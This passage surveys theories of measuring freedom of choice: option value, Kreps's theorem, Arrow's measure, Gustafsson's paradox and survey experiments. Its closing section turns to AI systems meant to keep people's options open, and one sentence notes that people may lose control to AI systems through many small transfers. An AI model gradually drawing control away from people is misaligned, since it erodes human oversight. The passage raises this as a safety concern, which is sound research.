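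The second condition also has the odd consequence that a second career adds to Bob's self-expression if he likes it slightly less than the first, but not if he likes them equally. Under Potoms and Lauwers' rule, by contrast, a second career adds something only if it is exactly as good as the first. Costella defends the condition by saying that someone who would happily toss a coin between two options does not care about expressing anything by choosing between them. This is plausible for an espresso and an americano, but less so for careers, where people may be unable to settle on one because both matter so much to them.

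The solution also does not make every comparison independent of adaptation. Suppose Bob cares about pay and about time at home. Doctors earn the most, then farmers, then farmhands, while farmers have the most time at home, then farmhands, then doctors. When Bob's favourite is being a doctor, farming and working as a farmhand both count, because each gives him more time at home. {doctor, farmhand} and {doctor, farmer} then tie, with two options that count in each. If farming becomes his favourite while the jobs and their rankings by pay and time at home stay the same, working as a farmhand no longer counts, because it is worse than farming in both respects, and {doctor, farmer} ranks higher.

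The hardest cases are those in which adaptation has changed the concerns themselves. Costella's example is a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every way that matters to her. On this account, being allowed to wear a miniskirt adds nothing to her self-expression. Costella accepts that it may add to her freedom, and treats such cases as a separate problem. But the worry about people who learn to want little applies most to her, because she has adapted more completely than Bob. We could count a ban on miniskirts as a loss of freedom for her only by using preferences she doesn't have, or by not using preferences at all.

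## Keeping options open when future preferences are unknown

People who do not yet know what they will want have a practical reason to keep several options open, as Jill did when she was unsure which career she would prefer. A measure of freedom based on this idea uses the preferences that the person may come to have, weighted by how likely they are, instead of the preferences of reasonable people.

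### Option value

In 1964, the economist Burton Weisbrod used the term "option value" for what people would pay to keep something available, such as a park they might one day want to visit. The option value of an item on a menu is the expected gain from keeping it available until the chooser knows more. According to Barberà and colleagues, other economists have used the same idea to explain why people hold money, which leaves them free to decide later what to buy.

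Suppose a traveller must decide now which means of transport to keep available. Rail travel will be worth 1 or 0 to them with equal probability, and so will road travel. The two values are independent. The traveller will never care about the colour of a car. They will learn their tastes before they travel and then take the best option they have.

| How tastes turn out (probability ¼ each) | {train} | {red car, blue car} | {train, red car} |
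|---|---|---|---|
| Both rail and road are worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only rail is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only road is worth 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither is worth 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

For someone who already has the red car, the train has an option value of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The blue car has none, because it is worth 0 whenever the red car is worth 0. The train adds value only if the traveller learns what each vehicle is worth before choosing. A traveller who had to choose now could expect only 1/2 from any of these menus.

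Variety matters here because similar options fail together, not because the traveller likes variety. The set {train, red car} would be worth only 1/2 if the traveller always turned out to like both rail and road or neither, and 1 if the traveller always turned out to like exactly one of them. Options that are otherwise very different can also fail together. For example, neither a beach nor an open-air concert helps someone who turns out to want a day indoors.

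Every one-option menu is worth 1/2, so the no-choice axiom holds in this example. Independence fails because the red car adds 1/4 to {train} but nothing to {blue car}.

### Kreps's theorem

Kreps gave this way of valuing menus its general form. Let a state s be one way in which the person's tastes may turn out, let p(s) be its probability, and let u(x, s) be what option x is worth in that state. The value of a menu is then the expected value of its best option:

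V(A) = the sum over all states s of p(s) × the highest u(x, s) for any x in A.

With only one state, this is the indirect-utility rule. Kreps asked which rankings of menus fit the formula for some choice of states, probabilities and utilities. If there are finitely many options, an ordering fits it exactly when it satisfies two axioms:

- If A contains everything in B, then A ≽ B.
- If A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

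Under the second axiom, if teaching adds nothing to {engineering}, it also adds nothing to {engineering, law}. The formula satisfies this axiom because B adds nothing to A only if, in every state with positive probability, something in A is at least as good as everything in B. This remains true when we add the options in C to both menus.

These axioms are much weaker than the one that characterises the indirect-utility rule, which requires A ∼ A ∪ B whenever A ≽ B. They allow {engineering, teaching} to rank above both {engineering} and {teaching}, as it should while Jill is undecided. Barberà and colleagues point out that the second axiom is satisfied automatically when no two menus tie. Any ranking without ties therefore fits the formula as long as adding options always improves a menu.

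### Probabilities as weights

In the transport example, each option turns out to be either acceptable or not. Let p_A be the probability that exactly the options in A are acceptable. A menu S then contains something acceptable with probability

V(S) = the sum of p_A over every set A that shares a member with S.

This is the formula for a diversity function, which adds up the weights of the attributes found on a menu. The weight of an attribute A is the probability that the options in A, and no others, turn out to be acceptable. For the traveller, {train}, {red car, blue car} and the set of all three vehicles each have a weight of 1/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that nothing is acceptable, whatever the menu.

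Conversely, we can turn any diversity function into probabilities by dividing its weights by their total. The weights used earlier for the train and the two cars were 1.1 for "train", 1 for "car" and 0.1 for each colour, which add up to 2.3. The resulting probabilities describe a traveller who has an 11/23 chance of accepting only the train, a 10/23 chance of accepting either car but not the train, and, for each colour, a 1/23 chance of accepting only the car of that colour. Nehring and Puppe note that their theory can be interpreted in terms of option value.

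This reading explains several features of diversity functions. The distance from x to y is the probability that x is acceptable and y is not. Single options tie if they are equally likely to be acceptable. Adding options has diminishing returns because a new option helps only if everything already on the menu is unacceptable, and this cannot become more likely as the menu grows.

The link also holds when options have degrees of value, rather than being simply acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose that in some state fish is worth 3, pasta 2 and soup 1. We can represent this state with three attributes, {fish}, {fish, pasta} and {fish, pasta, soup}, each with a weight equal to the state's probability. A menu with fish has all three attributes, and a menu whose best dish is pasta has two. The same method works for any nonnegative utilities, and we can make all utilities nonnegative by adding a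 constant within each state, which does not affect the ranking of menus. An ordering of menus therefore satisfies Kreps's two axioms exactly when some diversity function represents it. Nehring (1999) used the formula that recovers attribute weights from scores to give a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

### Constructing tastes from a ranking

To see why such weak axioms are enough, consider someone choosing where to spend a weekend who does not yet know what they will want to do there. They rank the possible menus of outings as follows, from best to worst:

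1. {museum, beach, cinema}
2. {beach, cinema}
3. {museum, cinema}
4. {museum, beach}
5. {museum}
6. {beach}
7. {cinema}

The museum is the best single outing, but the best pair is {beach, cinema}. To find tastes that fit this ranking, we give each set of outings a weight. A menu misses a set if it contains none of the set's outings. We work down the ranking, choosing weights so that each menu misses more total weight than the one above it. {beach, cinema} misses only {museum}, which we can give a weight of 1. {museum, cinema} misses only {beach}, which can have a weight of 2, and {museum, beach} misses only {cinema}, which can have a weight of 3.

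The menu {museum} misses {beach}, {cinema} and {beach, cinema}. The first two already weigh 5, so the third can have a weight of 0. {beach} must miss more than 5, so we give {museum, cinema} a weight of 2, which brings its total to 6. Giving {museum, beach} a weight of 4 brings the total for {cinema} to 7. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 12, gives these probabilities:

| Acceptable outings | Probability |
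|---|---|
| Museum only | 1/12 |
| Beach only | 2/12 |
| Cinema only | 3/12 |
| Museum and cinema | 2/12 |
| Museum and beach | 4/12 |

The museum is acceptable with probability 7/12, the beach with 6/12 and the cinema with 5/12. But the beach and the cinema are never both acceptable, so the probability that at least one of them is acceptable is 11/12. The method works in general because each step introduces a new set whose weight we can still choose. If some menus tie, we choose weights so that the sets each menu misses have the same total weight, which the second axiom ensures is possible.

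Barberà and colleagues use a ranking with this structure to discuss people who know their tastes but not which options will still be available, like a diner who books a table at a restaurant that may run out of some dishes. This uncertainty leads to the same rankings as uncertainty about tastes, unless each option's chance of remaining available is independent of the others. In that case, adding the most valuable option to two menus cannot reverse their order, because the other options matter only if it is unavailable, which is equally likely for both menus. In the ranking above, adding any one of the three outings to each of the other two reverses the order of those two, so none of the three could be the most valuable.

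### Different tastes behind the same ranking

The probabilities in the table are not the only ones that fit the ranking. We could have given {museum} a weight of 1.5, for example. The possible tastes themselves can also differ, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show for someone who ranks menus of three options by number. Two diners could both rank menus of fish, pasta and soup in this way:

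- The first diner will find exactly one dish acceptable, and it is equally likely to be any of the three. Menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- The second diner may end up with any of the six strict orderings of the dishes, all equally likely, and values the best dish at 3, the next at 2 and the worst at 1. The menus are worth 2, 8/3 and 3.

The two diners rank the menus identically, even though the first will always be indifferent between two of the dishes and the second will never be indifferent between any two.

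Even exact menu scores may not be enough to identify a person's possible tastes. For example, one person is certain to value fish at 3, pasta at 2 and soup at 1. Another is uncertain and has three equally likely states. Only fish is worth 3 in the first, fish and pasta are each worth 3 in the second, and all three dishes are each worth 3 in the third. In each state, any other dish is worth 0. The two people would give any particular menu the same score.

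Kreps later applied the theory to people who cannot list everything that might happen but want room to respond. By the theorem, they behave as if they had a list of possible future tastes. If many different lists fit their behaviour equally well, it is hard to treat one of them as their view of the future, and so hard to use the theory to find out what people expect.

Dekel and colleagues solve much of the problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers fish or a surprise dish that is equally likely to be pasta or soup. We then add a second surprise dish, equally likely to be fish or pasta. The first diner gains nothing, because in every state one of the original choices is at least as good. The second diner gains if they turn out to like pasta best and soup least, since fish and the original surprise are then worth 2 each and the new surprise is worth 2.5. With such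 menus, the set of possible future preferences is essentially unique, provided each satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility. We still can't separate how likely a state is from how much is at stake in it, because doubling every utility in a state has the same effect on V as doubling its probability.

### Arrow's measure of freedom

Kreps's theorem is about how people rank menus for themselves. In 1995, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed using the same expected value to measure freedom. Foster reports that Arrow thought freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences" but also that a useful concept of freedom must rank every pair of menus.

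Foster illustrates the measure with Kamala, whose taste in films depends on the evening. When she wants dancing, she values film w at 5, y at 0 and z at −3. When she wants fights, she values them at −5, 0 and 3. If she is equally likely to want either, her menus score as follows.

| Menu | Best film when she wants dancing | Best film when she wants fights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w}, {y} or {z} | 5, 0 or −3 | −5, 0 or 3 | 0 |
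| {y, z} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {w, y} | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| {w, z} or {w, y, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Arrow's measure never contradicts effective freedom, which ranks one menu at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good under every possible preference. Arrow's measure also ranks menus that effective freedom leaves unranked, such as {w, y} and {y, z}, but their order depends on the probabilities. If the chance of a dancing evening is below 3/8, {y, z} scores higher. Foster shows that one menu scores at least as high as another for every possible set of probabilities exactly when it offers at least as much effective freedom. Someone who has no idea how likely the preferences are therefore has little reason to go beyond effective freedom.

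The measure also requires us to compare the strength of preferences across states. If we multiplied all the fight-night values by 10, {y, z} would score 15 and {w, y} would still score 2.5, although Kamala would rank the films in the same order on each kind of evening. We may be able to make such comparisons between one person's moods, but it is harder when the possible preferences belong to very different lives, such as a monk's and a banker's.

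### When only the number of options matters

The counting rule returns if we know nothing about which options a person will prefer. Suppose there are n possible options, k of them are on the menu, and every strict ordering of the n options is equally likely. Each option that is not on the menu has a chance of 1/(k + 1) of being better than all k that are, since any of these k + 1 options is equally likely to be the best of them. There are n − k such options, so the best option on the menu has an expected rank of

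1 + (n − k)/(k + 1) = (n + 1)/(k + 1),

where 1 is the person's favourite. With ten possible options, this gives the following results.

| Options on the menu | Chance that it contains the favourite | Expected rank of its best option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.67 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.75 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.83 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 |

A longer menu always has a better expected rank, but each added option improves the rank by less. Foster shows that Arrow's measure also reduces to counting options in this case if the utility of an option is the number of options it is at least as good as.

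Foster takes this to show how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. Everyone would have to be as likely to prefer hopping home to walking as the reverse. The train would also have to be equally likely to come first, between the two cars or last in a traveller's ordering. If we exclude the two orderings that put the train between the cars and treat the other four as equally likely, variety matters again. With values of 3, 2 and 1 for the best, middle and worst vehicle, each vehicle alone is worth 2, {red car, blue car} is worth 2.5 and {train, red car} is worth 2.75. Counting ranks these two pairs equally, so it is wrong even if all we know is that the two cars are next to each other in the traveller's ordering.

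### Menus that depend on other people

When an outcome also depends on other people, as when two people trade goods, it is often unclear what each person's menu is. Barberà and colleagues credit the economist Kaushik Basu with raising this problem, and in 2001 they knew of no published solution.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* gives a definition for a large class of cases. A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. It is strategy-proof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. Two outcomes count as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they could have.

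In a vote between Yes and No, a voter's menu is {Yes, No} if their vote decides the result. Otherwise, it contains only the outcome that will happen anyway. The expected size of the menu is therefore one plus the probability of casting the deciding vote. Standard indices of voting power measure this probability under various assumptions about the other voters. If three people take turns to pick one of three objects, the first has a menu of three, the second of two and the third of one.

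The paper's theorem compares two people, in the same mechanism or in different ones, who have the same number of possible outcomes. Each person's own preferences are equally likely to be any strict ordering of those outcomes, while everyone else's preferences are fixed. The first person's menu is then at least as large as the second's if and only if, for every r, the first person is at least as likely as the second to get one of their top r outcomes. This is stronger than a comparison of expected ranks, which are 1, 4/3 and 2 for the three people taking turns.

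A related theorem requires no assumption about probabilities. Suppose that each outcome could be a person's unique favourite. One strategy-proof mechanism is then at least as good for that person as another, whatever preferences anyone has, exactly when its menu for them always contains everything on the other mechanism's menu. If it left out an outcome z that the other menu included, the person would do worse when z was their favourite. So one mechanism is at least as good for everyone, and sometimes better for somebody, exactly when it gives everyone at least as much freedom, in this sense, and gives somebody more.

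These theorems connect freedom with well-being across all the preferences that people might have. In any particular case, a person can have one without the other. For example, if everyone votes Yes, no single voter can change the result, so each has a menu of one option and is perfectly satisfied with it. The definition doesn't cover markets in which one person's choice would change how others behave, which the paper leaves to future work.

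### What uncertainty about preferences cannot justify

Under Kreps's formula, an option adds nothing to a menu if it has no chance of being strictly better than everything else on it. This usually gives Sen's answers about the beheading and the defective car, but it also gives no value to many respectable options. Kamala is never unhappy with film y, but it adds nothing to {w, z} because she always has something better to watch.

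The formula also faces the problem of people who learn to want little. Suppose Bob foresees that he will soon permanently prefer farming to medicine. Keeping medicine open then has no value for him, so by this measure he loses nothing if medical schools are banned. Considering his possible future preferences helps only if there is some chance that he will prefer medicine.

Some people would rather have fewer options, which Kreps's first axiom rules out. A dieter who fears giving in to temptation may rank {salad} above {salad, cake}. Dekel and colleagues also mention people who find long menus hard to analyse, and those who gain a strategic advantage by committing in advance. They drop the axiom for most of their analysis, so that a larger menu can be worse.

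If Jill's tastes are settled and her favourite career is sure to stay open, uncertainty cannot explain why choice would matter to her. She may still rank larger menus higher, but we cannot infer the reason from Kreps's theorem, because someone who values every additional option for its own sake, and so ranks menus by counting options, satisfies the axioms just as well as someone who is unsure what they will want. We might learn more from what people choose later, since someone who turns out to want the same thing every time had less need for flexibility.

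V also does not depend on who chooses. Suppose Jill is unsure what she will want, but a friend will always know and will hand her the best option on the menu without asking. She gets what she would have chosen herself, so the formula gives the menu the same value whether she or her friend chooses. Anyone who thinks Jill is missing something when her friend chooses must value her choosing for a reason other than her uncertainty.

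## Whether freedom of choice is valuable in itself

People who think Jill loses something when her friend chooses for her often say that freedom of choice has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. Gustafsson explains what this implies for someone who would buy insurance whether or not they had to. If freedom of choice has intrinsic value, then, other things being equal, it is better for them to face {buy, skip} than {buy}, even though they end up with the same policy at the same price.

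Sen takes the same view of the two starving people: the one who could have eaten is in a better situation overall.

Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ends, which can conflict, so they cannot avoid choosing between them. He concluded that freedom is an end in itself, and not something we need only until we clear up our confusions. Joseph Raz similarly valued choices in which different considerations favour different options, provided the options are good enough. Thomas Hurka appealed to agency, the ideal of making a difference to the world. A person who chooses the best of ten options is responsible for rejecting the other nine, while a person who has only that option is not.

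Suppose you prefer a to b and b to c. Gerald Dworkin pointed out that if choice has intrinsic value, it should sometimes be better to choose between b and c than to be given a. He thought this showed that choice has no such value. Keith Dowding replied that the implication isn't strange if choice does have value, and Cote, following Hurka, accepts it because people who choose are responsible for how their lives go. The implication is hard to believe about dinner but easier to believe about marriage, where many people would rather choose for themselves than have their parents pick someone slightly better.

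### Jones and Sugden's theorem

Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, illustrated the conflict between the no-choice axiom and their two principles, that significant options make a choice more valuable and insignificant ones make no difference, with the case of a prisoner. Guards lock the prisoner in a cell every night. One day the rules change, and the guards leave the cell unlocked but will shoot anyone who comes out. Every reasonable person would rather stay in the cell. Writing ≻ for "offers more valuable freedom of choice than" and ∼ for "offers equally valuable freedom of choice", the proof takes three lines:

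1. {stay, be shot} ≻ {be shot}, because staying is a significant addition.
2. {stay, be shot} ∼ {stay}, because being shot is an insignificant one.
3. So {stay} ≻ {be shot}, which contradicts the no-choice axiom.

Gustafsson thinks that someone who values choice can escape this fairly easily by rejecting the principle about significant options. Being able to stay in the cell is far better than certain death, but that may be only because the outcome is better. A choice made under threat of death is not a good example of valuable freedom, so one could say that all three menus offer equally little of it.

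### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson's own theorem avoids this escape. It has five conditions, which he thinks must all hold if freedom of choice has intrinsic value.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Value of rational diversity | If one can rationally prefer x to y, and can also rationally prefer y to x, then {x, y} ≻ {x}. |
| Insignificance of dominated options | Adding options does not make the freedom of choice better if every rational person prefers some option already on the menu to all of them. |
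| Harmlessness of expansions | Adding options never makes the freedom of choice worse. |
| Parity of no-choice situations | No one-option menu offers better freedom of choice than another. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B in this respect, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |

The value of rational diversity is weaker than Jones and Sugden's principle about significant options. It does not apply to the prisoner, since nobody can rationally prefer being shot.

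Now suppose that a person may be able to buy insurance, skip it or get it free. Buying reduces risk and skipping saves money, so one can rationally prefer either. But every rational person prefers free insurance to both. The contradiction follows quickly:

- {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, because expansions are harmless. By rational diversity, {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}. So {buy, skip, free} ≻ {buy}.
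- {buy, skip, free} ∼ {free}, because adding the two dominated options to {free} makes it neither better nor worse.
- So {free} ≻ {buy}, which contradicts parity.

The structure is common. *The Metric of Opportunity* (Sugden 1998) gives the example of a patient who can choose a dental operation that is painful, one that has side effects, or one with neither drawback.

Gustafsson rejects the value of rational diversity, and with it the intrinsic value of freedom of choice. Of the five conditions, only this one implies that some menus differ in this intrinsic value. But logic alone gives no reason to prefer this solution, since for each condition there is a way of comparing menus that violates it and satisfies the other four. Several of these ways of comparing menus are rules from earlier debates, applied with the preferences of rational people as the reference preferences.

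| Condition given up | How to compare menus | Result in the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational diversity | All menus tie | All tie |
| Insignificance of dominated options | Count the options | {buy, skip, free} ≻ {buy, skip} ≻ {free} ∼ {buy} |
| Harmlessness of expansions | Count the options that are best, or tied for best, under some rational preference | {buy, skip} ≻ {buy, skip, free} ∼ {free} ∼ {buy} |
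| Parity of no-choice situations | Require all rational preferences to agree about which menu has the better best option | {buy, skip, free} ∼ {free} ≻ {buy, skip} ≻ {buy} |
| Transitivity | The same, except that all one-option menus tie | {buy, skip, free} ∼ {free} ∼ {buy}, but {buy, skip, free} ≻ {buy} |

Gustafsson's case therefore depends on how hard it is to deny each condition while still believing that choice has intrinsic value. Robert Sugden objected that a similar argument would also show that democracy has no intrinsic value, since Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. Gustafsson replied that democracy probably is valuable only for its effects, and that there is little reason to accept one of Arrow's conditions. The second reply is stronger, because in it Gustafsson concedes that such arguments are only as good as their least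 plausible condition.

### Options that no rational person would choose

Hurka's view implies that dominated options add value, since they give a person more to turn down. In Gustafsson's counterexample, a boss tells an employee that she can keep her present salary or take any lower one, and doesn't pressure her to accept a cut. She can now turn down a great many salaries, but it is hard to believe that this has any value.

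He also gives a general argument in two steps. The first step adds to {free} two more free policies that differ from the original only in ways it would be irrational to care about. This adds nothing of value, because the person can't do anything new that matters. The second step makes the two new policies worse, so that one becomes paying for insurance and the other becomes having none. Making options worse cannot improve anyone's freedom of choice, so the resulting set, {buy, skip, free}, is no better than {free}.

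Cote rejects both steps. Even near-duplicates give a person at least a little say over how their life turns out. Once the duplicates have become different, the person's life could go in very different ways, so they are much more responsible for how it goes. People do choose irrationally, for example by giving too much weight to losses, and they are responsible when they do. Someone might take pride in avoiding such mistakes, or enjoy making them to annoy the people who call them mistakes.

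Cote presents Gustafsson as assuming that if freedom has intrinsic value, every additional option must have some intrinsic value. Gustafsson's proof does not require this assumption, but it does require the condition about dominated options, so Cote's reply still matters. The second step is more doubtful than the first. In this case, making options worse also makes them different, and many people value choice because it lets them decide between different things.

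Gustafsson anticipates this and offers to restrict the condition to additions that do not increase diversity. He says the relevant attributes of the three insurance options are safety and costing nothing, and that free insurance already has both. This relies on his view that bad attributes, such as being uninsured, do not contribute to valuable diversity. Someone who values being able to take risks would disagree.

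One can also deny that any options are dominated. On a view associated with David Hume, no preference is irrational in itself, so nobody has to prefer free insurance to paying for it. Cote notes that this is the prevailing view of rationality in economics and philosophy. Gustafsson replies that a Humean who values choice then cannot explain why a car with a defective gearbox adds nothing to a buyer's menu.

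### When a better option leaves less to decide

The dental operation also casts doubt on the claim that adding an option never does harm, because adding the option without drawbacks leaves the patient nothing to think about. Sugden grants that nobody would want to face the harder decision between pain and side effects, but sees no reason why developing valuable faculties should be pleasant.

Gustafsson points out that developing one's faculties is a benefit of choosing, so it gives choice only instrumental value. But someone could hold that making significant decisions is valuable in itself. Against this view, Gustafsson imagines that some rational people strongly prefer buying insurance to skipping it, others strongly prefer skipping it, and all of them only slightly prefer free insurance to their next best option. If significant decisions are valuable in themselves, offering free insurance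 would take away such a decision and provide almost nothing in return. Gaining a good option would then make people worse off overall, which Gustafsson thinks would be a strange thing for a liberal to say.

This reply is open to an objection. Giuliano Pontara argued that getting something slightly better than every option on a menu, without any choice, is better than choosing from the menu. Gustafsson thinks that a believer in the value of choice could reasonably disagree. If so, {buy, skip} can be better overall than {free}. But {free} and {buy, skip, free} lead to the same outcome, and by the condition on dominated options, the larger menu offers no better freedom of choice than {free}. Anyone who disagrees with Pontara and accepts that condition should therefore also rank {buy, skip} above {buy, skip, free} overall, which is the conclusion Gustafsson finds strange.

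Jones and Sugden explained their own paradox differently, and their explanation also applies to Gustafsson's. They thought people have two ideas of what makes a choice valuable. One is that the menu can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, and the other is that the menu requires a significant act of choice. Each principle looks right because we read it with whichever idea supports it.

Gustafsson answers that we can combine all such ideas into one overall value, to which the five conditions should apply. But the overall value may violate a condition if one of its parts does. {free} satisfies people's preferences better than {buy} does, and neither requires a decision, so {free} has the higher overall value, which violates parity. To avoid this, Gustafsson has to say that satisfying many preferences is not part of the value of freedom of choice. This may be right, but it is a claim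 about what "freedom of choice" means, and Jones and Sugden's point was that people use the phrase for both ideas.

### Having only one option

Sen objects to parity by comparing three Sundays. On the first, you choose to read *Cymbeline* from among all your books. On the second, someone orders you to read *Cymbeline*, and on the third, someone orders you to read a matinee idol's memoirs, which you would never have picked. Sen says it would be absurd to call you equally unfree on the last two.

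Gustafsson defends parity from two premises. The first is that one-option menus offer no choice, so they cannot differ in freedom of choice. The second is that if two menus do not differ in freedom of choice, neither can have better freedom of choice than the other. He suggests that Sen means something broader, the freedom to lead the life one would choose. Cote thinks Sen's cases are about voluntariness. On this reading, you read *Cymbeline* voluntarily because you would have read it anyway, even though you are not free to read anything else.

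This defence is convincing. People who value opportunity in Sen's sense can reject parity and keep a consistent ranking, but they are then partly valuing the quality of what a person gets. That would not explain what Jill loses when her friend chooses for her.

Matthew Kramer argues that one-option menus do not exist, because anyone free to do something is also free not to do it. Gustafsson avoids the objection by allowing an option to be something that happens to a person, such as getting insurance automatically.

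Transitivity is the condition that the fewest people would want to give up to keep the claim that choice is valuable in itself. Pattanaik and Xu suggested that the importance of attributes may vary with a person's values and with social norms, which could make comparisons between menus intransitive. But Gustafsson's proof concerns one person at one time, so we can assume that values and norms stay the same throughout.

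### Value that does not depend on particular options

Ian Carter's claim that freedom has non-specific value differs from the claim that it has intrinsic value, though the two are easily confused. His comparison of freedom with money shows the difference, since few people want money for its own sake. Someone who accepts Gustafsson's conclusion can therefore still agree with Carter that freedom as such is worth having, because more of it makes people more likely to be able to do things that nobody can yet specify.

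Cote makes the stronger claim that freedom is valuable in itself, because being free gives a person a special moral status, that of someone who can say that their life is their own doing. The quality of the options affects how valuable this is. If an option is terrible, we often excuse people for not taking it, so having it does little to make them responsible for what they do instead. Cote's measure of the intrinsic value of a menu A is

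(D(A) − 1) × the sum of v(x) over all options x in A.

D is Cote's bell-curve measure of diversity, scaled so that D equals 1 for a single option. The number v(x), between 0 and 1, represents the share of relevant situations in which x is good enough to make the person responsible for their choice. One-option menus all score 0, as parity requires. Free insurance alone therefore scores 0, while {buy, skip, free} scores more, so Cote avoids the paradox by rejecting the insignificance of dominated options.

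The formula can give a set a higher score when a terrible option is added. Two good and very different options score about (2 − 1) × 2 = 2. Suppose we add being beheaded at dawn, with a v of 0. It is unlike the other two, so D rises to about 3 and the score doubles to (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. A measure sensitive to quality should fall, but this one rises because the beheading still counts fully towards diversity.

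We could repair the measure by calculating D only from options that are good enough. The beheading would then add nothing. Paying for insurance would still count if it is a decent option in itself, even though free insurance is better. This seems the most promising way to resist Gustafsson's argument. His examples are persuasive partly because the extra options are either bad or very similar to what the person already has. It is less obvious that a good career adds nothing to Jill's freedom just because every rational person in her position would prefer another. But if "good enough" excludes an option that the person values, we again have to decide whose standards to use.

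### Experiments on the value of menus

In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who need minor surgery and four days in hospital to recover. Each patient's insurance plan offers a menu of one to three hospitals, rated out of 100 for staff (not counting doctors) and for comfort. For 15 pairs of menus, participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better, all things considered.

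The researchers counted an answer as placing intrinsic value on freedom if the participant thought one plan offered more freedom and preferred it, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. The average participant had about seven opportunities to give such an answer and did so in 48 per cent of them. Of the participants who had any opportunity, 85 per cent gave such an answer at least once and 58 per cent at least three times. A published version, *Freedom counts* (2025), reports the same main result.

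The most informative comparisons add a hospital that is worse in both respects than one already on the menu.

| Hospital added (staff, comfort) | Larger menu has more freedom | Larger menu is the better plan | Smaller menu is the better plan | Plans equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (68, 88), to (70, 90) and (71, 89) | 67% | 41% | 15% | 45% |
| (60, 60), to the same two | 64% | 36% | 19% | 46% |
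| (20, 30), to the same two | 55% | 25% | 28% | 48% |
| (71, 89), to (80, 75) and (95, 95) | 68% | 25% | 11% | 64% |

In these comparisons, a sizeable minority of people, but never a majority, thought that adding a hospital nobody had reason to choose improved the plan. Slightly more people thought that the very bad hospital made the plan worse than thought it made the plan better. The headline figures do not show this because they also include people who thought that the smaller menu offered more freedom and was the better plan. In the comparison with the very bad hospital, about 1,660 answers counted as placing intrinsic value on freedom, but only about 1,200 participants preferred the larger menu, so more than a quarter of the 1,660 must have preferred the smaller one.

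Some participants accepted the trade-off that Dworkin thought absurd. About 28 per cent preferred a plan with three hospitals rated (80, 80), (69, 91) and (71, 89) to one with a single hospital rated (81, 92), which is better than all three in both respects. When the three hospitals were much worse, the figure fell to 16 per cent.

Ferreira and colleagues also matched each survey participant's answers to the closest of 23 theoretical rules. In judging freedom, 68 per cent of participants gave answers that fitted rules based mainly on the number of options, including 38 per cent whose answers fitted plain counting. In judging the overall quality of the plans, only 16 per cent gave answers that fitted rules of this kind. Participants, like theorists, were divided on the no-choice axiom. When they compared a plan offering only a hospital rated (80, 80) with one offering only a hospital rated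 (60, 60), 55 per cent said the two gave equal freedom and 42 per cent said the better hospital gave more.

Some participants may have valued extra hospitals for practical reasons, such as having one closer to home. The researchers think this cannot explain why anyone would want a hospital rated (20, 30). They also argue that uncertainty about preferences cannot explain the value of dominated hospitals. A larger worry is that participants were judging hypothetical plans for other people and did not have to make the choice or live with it.

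The results can be quite different when people value menus for themselves. Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, found that participants in their experiments were averse to choice, valuing a menu significantly less than its best option alone. This conflicts with the indirect-utility rule, but in the opposite direction from the hospital survey. Participants valued menus more when the inferior options were better. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people either fear making a bad decision later or judge a menu as a whole without thinking through what they would pick. Ferreira and colleagues object that such experiments do not directly test whether people care about freedom, because participants who choose between menus keep their freedom overall (someone who picks {tea} over {tea, coffee} has already decided against coffee).

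Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, developed a method for measuring whether people want to make a decision themselves, controlling for any better result they might get by doing so. A majority of participants preferred to choose for themselves, but a substantial minority preferred not to. This is close to the case of Jill and her friend, and it suggests that many people, though not all, would mind having the friend choose.

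Attitudes also vary between countries, more than the hospital survey suggests. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that a preference for choosing was widespread in general population samples from nine countries, but that its strength differed starkly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who attach more importance to self-reliance and personal identity, which fits the idea that choosing matters because it lets people express who they are. This variation raises a problem for the claim that choice is valuable for everyone, because someone who would rather not choose may get little or none of that value from a larger menu.

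## AI systems designed to keep people's options open

A measure of how much choice people have can also serve as an objective for an AI system. A powerful system that lacks information about what people want could do great damage by pursuing the wrong goal on their behalf. Some researchers therefore propose that such a system should preserve or enlarge what people can bring about, whatever they turn out to want. The reasoning is the same as for option value, except that the AI system is the one lacking information about preferences.

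The usual alternative is to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this because preferences change, different preferences can explain the same behaviour, and predictions of preferences are always uncertain. Safety is another reason to measure people's power directly. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that people may lose control to AI systems through many small transfers, none of which looks important at the time.

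### Empowerment

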